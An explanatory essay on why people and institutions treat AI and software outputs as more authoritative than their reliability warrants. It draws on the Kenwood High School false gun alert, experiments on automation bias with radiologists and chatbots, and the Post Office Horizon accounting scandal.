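# How AI outputs come to be treated as authoritative beyond their actual capability

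## What it means for an output to have more authority than its accuracy supports

On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's hand movement as a possible threat. School safety staff looked at the images and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The principal had not noticed the cancellation and passed the alert on. Police arrived and drew their guns on a student who was holding a bag of chips, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

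The software sent its alert as a request for someone to look at a picture. By 7:23 p.m., according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the first officer was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". The only new evidence in between was the staff's own look at the images, which made a gun less likely.

People and institutions often treat a computer's output as having settled a question that it could at most help to answer, and they often do this with much simpler systems.

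### Authority and reliability

The authority of an output is how far people let it settle a question in place of their own judgment or other evidence. Its reliability is how often it is right on the task and under the conditions in which people use it. A manager can increase an output's authority with a memo telling staff to follow it, but the memo doesn't make the output more reliable.

In 2009 the writer Clay Shirky used the phrase "algorithmic authority" for the trust people place in aggregators and filters such as Google. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, he wrote that an authoritative source is one that you and the other members of your group trust together. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) likewise treats authority as something people confer on a system. Philosophers often use the word more strictly.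 *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition on which a source is an epistemic authority for you only if you believe it is better placed than you to answer the question and it really is. Under that definition, an unreliable source cannot be an authority. Shirky's looser sense is more useful for cases in which people believe a source is better placed than they are but nobody has established that it is.

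An output has more authority than its reliability supports when people defer to it in cases where their own judgment, or other available evidence, was more likely to lead them to the right answer. The output may still be correct in some of those cases. An output can also have too little authority, as when people ignore a system that would have served them better than their own opinion.

### Three mechanisms

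Habitual deference means following an output by routine, without asking whether it is likely to be right. A payroll clerk who has accepted a thousand of the software's corrections accepts the next one without reading it. The habit is often sensible, since checking a thousand correct entries takes time and finds nothing. It can gradually become what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who consult it and follow the machine anyway. It treats the first as a kind of negligence and the second as misplaced trust.

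Opaque presentation is a different problem, in which a system shows its result without the method, error rate or uncertainty that a person would need to judge it. A loan officer's screen might read "declined", with no figure for how many such applicants would have repaid. Human experts show to some extent when they may be wrong, by hesitating or contradicting themselves. Lange argues that AI systems lack these markers of failure, so a guess can look the same as a near-certainty. At Kenwood, the display could hide more basic information. The state's inspector general for education found that a user who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message, The Banner reported.

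Institutional absorption of responsibility occurs when an organisation's rules, targets and divisions of labour let a person follow an output without answering for it, and no one else answers for it either. For example, a benefits caseworker might have to write a page to justify departing from the computed figure but nothing to accept it, even though the supplier's contract makes the caseworker the decision-maker.

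These mechanisms often occur together, but any one of them can give an output too much authority. A driver who follows a navigation app down a road signposted as closed can see the sign and has no employer to blame, but may follow the app out of habit alone. Someone who sees a risk score for the first time, wants to check it and will bear the consequences of a mistake has neither habit nor institutional cover, but can't check a number that comes with no explanation. As an example of the institutional mechanism, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions.

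*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour, and notes that a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Asking those judges how much they trusted the tools would therefore not have shown how much they relied on them.

### When to follow the machine

A person can follow or reject a machine's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the following names for the four outcomes.

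| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
| **The person rejects it** | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

How often people follow a machine is a poor guide to how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example, rounded here, in which a machine is right on 200 of 300 yes-or-no cases and a person follows it on 200 and overrides it on 100. With those same 100 overrides, the person could get all 300 cases right, if every override corrects a mistake, or only 100 right, if every override rejects a correct answer.

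Good reliance means following a machine's advice when the machine is more likely than you to be right on the case at hand. People can't simply follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because if they already knew which it was, they would not need the advice. A machine with a 55% chance of being right is a poor adviser, but a person with a 51% chance should still take its advice. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises earlier designs for adjusting people's trust to the machine's chance of being right while largely overlooking their own.

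Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the rule a formal basis. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the machine's answer, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. Using payoffs accounts for some mistakes being worse than others, as missing a gun may be worse than raising a false alarm. The framework also separates two faults: following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and following it at about the right rate but on the wrong cases.

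### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 70 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. Always following a machine that is right on 80 raises the person's score to 80, but always following one that is right on 60 lowers it to 60.

Choosing case by case could beat both policies. If the person and the 80% machine make mistakes independently, they are both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the questions.

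| Out of 100 questions | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Person wrong** | 24 | 6 |

On the other 94 questions at least one of them is right, so someone who always sided with whichever was right would score 94%. The two disagree on 38 questions. Since these are yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right each time, the machine on 24 and the person on 14. Someone who knows only these averages should therefore side with the machine in every disagreement, and would score 80%. Gaining the remaining 14 points is hard because it requires recognising the particular questions on which the machine is wrong and the person is right.

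Lange sets out a philosophical version of this reasoning, the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms you, your best route to a correct view is to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two risks lowering your accuracy. The argument is sound for a person who cannot tell when the source is wrong. Even a weak machine can be useful, though. If their errors are independent, the person and the 60% machine are both wrong on only 12 of the 100 questions, so someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would score 88%. The ten-point loss comes from following the machine every time.

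Independence is a strong assumption. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures departures from it by the covariance between the two parties' errors, which is positive when their mistakes overlap more than independence would predict. Writing *c* for that covariance, the best possible score for the 70% person and the 80% machine is

1 − (0.3 × 0.2 + *c*).

If the person is wrong wherever the machine is wrong, *c* is 0.14 and the ceiling drops to 80%, which leaves nothing to gain by picking. If the two never err on the same question, *c* is −0.06 and the ceiling is 100%. Errors overlap for ordinary reasons, and *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its diagnostic shortcuts. A program trained on their past readings might well learn the same blind spots.

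No general rule for combining human and AI predictions always achieves the best possible accuracy. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two parties who each state a calibrated probability, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. They do find one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party catches the other's obvious errors.

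### Why people rarely know where they stand

People who use an AI system seldom know how accurate it is or how accurate their own judgments are. The supplier's accuracy figure comes from test cases, which may differ from the cases users handle. Users also can't always check their own decisions. A loan officer who turns an applicant down never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. So someone can follow a system for years believing it is right 80% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time.

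A probability shown with an alert may not help a principal judge it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to the Kenwood students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the county's schools over two years required police notification. Matthews cautions that the software was not necessarily wrong 99% of the time, since some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A principal needs to know how often an alert like this one turns out to be a gun, and neither figure measures that.

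Even someone who knew both averages would still have to judge the case at hand. As Mishra and colleagues point out, a person who receives the same kind of output every time has no basis for following it on one occasion and overriding it on the next. They need some cue that varies with the chance of error. Lange, who rejects wholesale replacement of one's own reasons, proposes deferring by default to a system of established superiority and reconsidering in four circumstances:

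- the question falls outside the domain in which the system was validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

When the people whose job was to review the alert at Kenwood cancelled it, that was a disagreement of this kind. To apply the other tests, people need to know something about what the system was validated on and what information it used, which an opaque display doesn't show.

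### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task if it is measurably better than the best people at that task under stated conditions. The word means very little unless the task and conditions are specified. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that "super-human performance" might mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or the collective ability of humanity. The 80% machine in the example is better than a person who scores 70%. If the best specialist scores 90%, the machine is not superhuman, and that specialist would score ten points lower by always following it.

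Comparisons between AI systems and people also have to be fair. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language-understanding systems outperformed people, and found problems in the benchmarks that favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that the evidence at the time could not show whether the systems or people were better. AI systems are far stronger now, but a claim that they outperform people still needs a fair test.

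Bar exams are designed for people, and a high mark is informative about a human candidate because people who do well also tend to have other abilities that lawyers need. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that this link may not hold for a machine. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could be superhuman at the exam and still unable to practise law as well as a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems in general to have uneven abilities, superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and to make occasional errors that few humans would make, even where the systems are strong. For example, a chess program that beats every human player cannot find its way to city hall. They conclude that a silly mistake does not prove that a system lacks outstanding abilities, and that excellence on one type of task does not justify assumptions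 about the next. Inferring one skill from a related one works tolerably well with people. When we make the same inference about machines, a system that earned authority on one task by outperforming people in a fair test can gain authority on tasks where nobody has checked it.

### Why simple software belongs in the account

None of the three mechanisms requires machine learning. Milella and Cabitza recall the television comedy *Little Britain USA*, in which a hospital admissions clerk proposes joint replacement surgery for a child who is there for a routine procedure, and answers the mother's protest with "the computer says no". The computer in the joke could be any hospital database. Staff can fall into the habit of accepting an accounting program's totals. A points formula simple enough to work out by hand can reach its users without an error rate. A manager can require written reasons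 from anyone who departs from the program's or the formula's result.

A simple system can also deserve its authority. Many people let a calculator replace their own arithmetic, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) ties legitimate authority of this kind to a sufficient understanding of what the technology does. It is harder to judge how much authority a chatbot deserves, because its text may represent the subject faithfully in one answer and poorly in the next. Simple systems are also easier to study, because investigators who obtain the code or the formula can often work out why an output was wrong and compare that with how far people had let it determine their decisions.

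## Experiments in which people were given wrong advice by a machine

In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine will be right and when it will be wrong, and they compare people who see its advice with people who don't. This lets them find out how the advice changes people's decisions, whereas nobody can know what the principal at Kenwood would have done without the software.

Much of the early work concerned pilots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues used cockpit simulators to study how people work with automated aids, and they described two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is acting on the machine's signal despite contrary evidence, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light signals a fire, even though every gauge reads normal. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave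 no signal, as when a pilot does nothing about an overheating engine because the warning light is off, even though the gauge shows the problem.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published what Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a newly developed AI product. The researchers had invented the product and chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

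| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop from the first column to the second may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy in the first column. Neither column shows how accurate the radiologists were when they read alone.

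The first column also shows a different mistake, which is that inexperienced readers did not follow about one correct suggestion in five. If these rates hold across the 40 later images, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right overall and the very experienced about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the inexperienced readers would have done better that way, even though wrong advice misled them most often.

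Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it can't show how often such advice misleads them in an ordinary screening clinic.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as the work of either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be how doctors ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

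In a small eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in routine work. The results show how an alert system can do harm when it displays nothing, if its users take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

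Knowing about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For about half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

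### A chatbot secretly set to be wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants could choose whether to ask an AI for help, whereas Dratsch's radiologists were always shown a suggestion. The 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

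Some participants worked alone, while others could choose to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, embedded in the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random. It added a short justification to every answer and presented the wrong ones confidently.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

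The 79.8% figure includes some people who would have made the same mistake without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have reached by themselves. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better way to measure the effect of the chatbot's advice.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
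| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points when its answer was wrong and raised it by about 25 when its answer was right. These figures include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it averaged roughly 51%, slightly better than people without it. A person who solves 46% of such puzzles alone does no worse on average by following a source that is right on 50%. But participants didn't know how often the chatbot was right, and they could seldom tell which answers to reject.

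People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. In the pooled trials where participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. Participants overruled the chatbot and answered correctly in 19.7% of these trials, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly in the other 7.1%.

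Surrender may not be the right word for all of the 73.2%. The researchers classified people by their answers, so they counted someone who studied the justification and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the number without reading. Jovchevski and colleagues draw this distinction between neglecting contrary evidence and misplacing trust after looking at it. The case for surrender rests partly on who resisted and partly on what happened when the researchers rewarded accuracy. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, while people who reported more trust in AI followed them more often.

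### What time pressure, pay and feedback changed

The second experiment gave some participants a 30-second limit, which Shaw and Nave expected to increase reliance on the chatbot. The limit made people worse at the puzzles, but they consulted the chatbot about as often as before and followed its wrong answers at almost the same rate, 72.3% against 74.6% without the limit. In the pooled data, people under time pressure overruled the chatbot when it was wrong and reached the correct answer on only 6.2% of the trials where they had consulted it. They more often rejected its answer but failed to find a better one in time.

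Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online for the third experiment. About half could earn twenty cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed slightly more of the correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. People had become more selective rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general, and many could evidently catch its errors when they had a reason to look.

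Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the design can't separate their effects. The money may have made people try harder, but the feedback may also have shown them that this chatbot was often wrong, which would justify trusting it less however hard they tried.

Another reason not to regard pay and feedback as a cure is that wrong answers from the chatbot still held people back, even though they got better at the puzzles in general. Each participant solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy was therefore about 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none in the ordinary group, and about 19 points lower in the group given pay and feedback. The unaided figures rest on a single puzzle per person, and the difference between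 the two gaps may be chance, but the gap did not disappear.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested how a chatbot affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. Everyone faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered. The researchers picked details that are rarely mentioned online, because a language model trained on online text is likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

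In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The three larger experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants. A correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. In the second of the three, participants saw the payment rule again before every question. In the third, the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically.

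| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no money (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, money with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

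In every row without money, the share of correct answers (the two right-hand columns) fell by more than half. If people had used the AI only to replace "I don't know" with a wrong guess, that share would have stayed the same. Some participants must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, in favour of the model's.

Confidence, by contrast, was higher with AI. In the one experiment that measured it, people without AI or money rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and people with AI and no money at 75.9. One would normally expect people whose own recollection conflicts with advice to become less sure, and perhaps to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond.

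Having money at stake helped a little. Participants who could lose money on a wrong answer asked for advice on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for those with nothing at stake. They also gave more correct answers and, in some of the experiments, declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people who had no AI. At these stakes, a person should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. Judging by the figures from the experiment with reminders, people without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while people with AI lost about six cents.

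Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on willingness to decline, but money and AI had more or less independent effects. People were therefore strongly drawn to the AI's answer but could partly resist it. This resembles an older finding they cite from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy. Participants in these AI experiments deferred to the software even though none had an employer who would blame them for disagreeing with it. Over-reliance therefore doesn't require an institution that takes responsibility away from the individual, though the evidence on accountability suggests that such an institution would make it worse.

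### Why rigged questions cannot measure the everyday cost

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong so that they could distinguish sensible delegation from excessive deference. If the AI were usually right, it would be sensible for people to stop saying "I don't know". The researchers argue that deferring to an AI that is nearly always wrong can't be delegation to a reliable tool.

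That is true of the tool they used, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Someone who has found chatbots useful for other questions, and who only faintly remembers a football film, might reasonably expect the chatbot to be more accurate than their own memory. The experiment shows that people could not recognise these answers as wrong. Whether they were unreasonable to accept them depends on what they had reason to believe about the chatbot, which the experiment did not measure.

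The everyday cost of wrong advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let *e* be the share of questions on which the machine errs, *G* the accuracy people gain from having it when it is right, and *L* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The average effect of having the machine is

(1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *G* was about 25 points and *L* about 14. If the chatbot had always been wrong, people with access to it would have done about 14 points worse. At the actual error rate of about one half, they did about five points better, and at an error rate of 5% they would do about 23 points better. On these numbers, the chatbot would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles before people would be better off without it. A study that uses only wrong answers measures *L* but not the other terms. Marcoccia and colleagues did try their questions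 on several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

The formula assumes that *G* and *L* stay the same when *e* changes, and they may not. People who use a system that is nearly always right may stop checking it, so that each rare error does more damage. Dratsch and colleagues relied on something like this when they opened with ten correct suggestions. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The formula also counts every mistake as equally bad, but a wrong answer about a turtle's colour in a cartoon costs someone ten cents, while sending armed police to a school because of a false alert may do far more harm than many correct alerts do good.

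These experiments therefore show how people behave in ordinary life, but not how much harm that behaviour does. When people ask for an answer and get a wrong one, they usually accept it and become more confident.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

In all of these studies, the form of the machine's answers gave people little help in telling good ones from bad. Many chatbots now also display text that looks like the reasoning behind an answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is a series of intermediate steps that a language model generates before its final output, and companies often summarise it for users. Generating the steps tends to make the final answer more accurate, but the steps don't always correspond to the process that produced it.

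*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues, without an experiment of its own, that displays of step-by-step reasoning might increase deference to AI. A sequence such as "first I identify the variables, then I compare them" makes a program look like something that thinks. People defer to a thinker only if they also believe it knows more than they do, which is why they don't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. The long-standing image of computers as precise and objective supplies that belief. The paper cites a study of clinicians in which an AI's explanation conflicted with known medical facts, and some of them concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

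Several experiments have tested parts of this argument. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people brought personal problems to a chatbot, which in some conditions displayed a "thinking" message for five seconds before it replied. The researchers generated the advice the same way in every condition. When the message stressed expertise and evidence, participants regarded the chatbot as more competent and trustworthy. This supports the claim about perceived superiority, but the researchers measured only impressions, not whether people followed bad advice.

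Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured behaviour in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, the strongest of these experiments. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates a company would hire. The outcome depended on ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with fit counting the most. In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI had the fit rating. In the next 20, only the participants had it, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't. In each round, participants made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice.

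People used what they knew. Among those who saw only the AI's recommendation, final choices agreed with it 88.7% of the time in the first half and 77.3% in the second. Among those who also saw a long version of its reasoning, choices agreed 81.7% of the time in the second half. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for the group that saw no reasoning and 15.0 points for the group that saw the long version. A brief version of the reasoning affected agreement about as much as the long one.

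The differences were modest, a few points in each case, but the conditions favoured independent judgment. Participants had already committed to an answer, knew exactly what the AI was missing and earned money for being right. The reasoning contained no information about the missing rating, but it still moved some of them towards the AI's answer.

Results from a smaller study are less clear. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. There were 25 people in each condition. According to the paper's summary, seeing the AI's reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, but the figures for the full reasoning text do not match this. Acceptance of correct answers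 rose from 60.4% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong answers was almost unchanged, at 54.2% and 54.0%. The summary better fits the results for a one-sided argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model. This raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%, though with so few people a difference of about four points could easily be noise.

Readers may also miss faults in the reasoning an AI displays. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral situation and the reasoning behind it. In most cases the researchers had inserted a flaw. About two-thirds of readers shown a contradiction or an invented detail noticed it, but only 39% of those shown reasoning with a necessary step missing noticed the gap. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error, so the true rate of detection was lower than these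 figures suggest.

People who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report a flaw. Agreement may have made them careless, or noticing a flaw may have made them disagree, and the correlation is consistent with both. The effect of tone is easier to interpret because Park and colleagues assigned it at random. When they rewrote the reasoning with phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt", the odds that a reader would report an error fell by roughly two-fifths. The confident style made people look less closely at the reasoning but hardly changed how often they agreed with the verdict.

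Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than the argument they test. Seeing an AI's reasoning can raise people's opinion of the AI and draw them towards its answer when they have good reason to depart from it. The measured effects of seeing the reasoning on behaviour are much smaller than the effect of seeing an answer at all.

### People who ignore good advice

Other research has found that people can also rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when avoiding it is the wrong choice. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. Research on advice from other people also finds that people usually defer too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work in which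 people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when moving halfway would have made them more accurate.

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through six complex written cases with either their usual reference materials or those materials plus GPT-4. Expert raters scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had used the model. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

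Physicians might have done much better by simply copying the model's work. Goh and colleagues suggested that they may have rejected good advice, asked poor questions, or stuck too closely to their first ideas. But as Sánchez notes, the trial tested none of these explanations. Some physicians may never have gotten the right diagnosis from the model, in which case they could not have rejected it. The trial was also small. The plausible effect of having GPT-4 ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of eight, so a modest benefit remains possible.

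Some people in these experiments relied on the machine too little. Dratsch's radiologists turned down some correct suggestions, and in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Those 170 scored about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong, so they avoided its errors but also missed its help.

### When each mistake is likelier

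These findings are compatible if people's attitudes to machines vary with the situation. The studies differ in what participants already knew, what they could learn about the machine's mistakes and how hard it was to check an answer. Nobody has varied all of these in a single experiment, so comparisons between the studies are suggestive at best.

Prior knowledge appears to protect people against wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as inexperienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a similar result in dermatology, where explanations from a language model increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better. A physician with a diagnosis already in mind has a judgment to defend, unlike someone trying to remember what vehicle a character drove in an Italian comedy. Confidence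 in their own judgment can also make experts dismiss correct advice.

People who see an algorithm fail become less willing to rely on it, an effect called algorithm aversion, and one conspicuous failure may put them off a system that is still more accurate than they are. Chen and colleagues deliberately withheld feedback between rounds, and participants in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments never learned which of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. When Shaw and Nave paid participants and told them the result after each puzzle, they overruled wrong answers twice as often. Much real work also gives no feedback. A loan officer who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid will not develop an aversion to the software that recommended the rejection.

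People may follow wrong advice and ignore good advice partly because the advice is hard to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difficulty explains why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps in large trials but did not measurably help them with complex diagnoses. When software marks a spot on an image, a doctor can look at the spot. When it proposes a diagnosis, checking the proposal takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Someone who can't do that work has to rely on their general opinion of the machine, and will tend to follow it if that opinion is high and ignore it if it is low. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a participant whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer, which fits the first of these tendencies.

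## The Post Office accounts and the presumption that computers are right

People in the experiments tended to believe the machine too readily, but the sub-postmasters who used the Post Office's accounting software often didn't believe it. Sub-postmasters run most of Britain's local post offices as self-employed agents, and they complained that the software was reporting losses that had not happened. The Post Office believed the software, and the courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting.

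The Post Office began installing Horizon, software run by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon, which was not AI, recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have.

### How a software fault became missing money

At the end of each accounting period, the branch counted its cash and compared the total with Horizon's figure, which was in essence

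expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out.

If the count came to less than the expected figure, the screen showed a shortfall. A fault that recorded a receipt twice raised the expected figure without putting any money in the till, so the resulting shortfall looked the same on the screen as one caused by theft.

In October 2015, for example, a sub-postmaster serving Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to move on, and the sub-postmaster pressed Enter repeatedly, which recorded the delivery four times. Horizon therefore counted £32,000 in cash from an £8,000 delivery, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. This fault was fairly easy to recognise because the same delivery appeared four times. Other faults arose when counters exchanged data with each other or with the central system, which a sub-postmaster could not inspect.

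The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated a shortfall as such a loss unless the sub-postmaster could explain it. Horizon let sub-postmasters pay the money in at once or have it charged to their account with the Post Office, but it had no button for disputing the figure. To dispute it, they had to ring a helpline, and many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such trouble. A sub-postmaster who heard this would naturally suspect their staff or their own arithmetic.

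Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, rang for help dozens of times in 2004 as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he defended himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge treated the accounts Castleton had signed as a settled statement of what he owed, so he had to prove them wrong. He lost in 2007, and costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. Castleton had signed the accounts because a branch had to complete them to keep trading, but his signature was then used as evidence that Horizon's figure was right.

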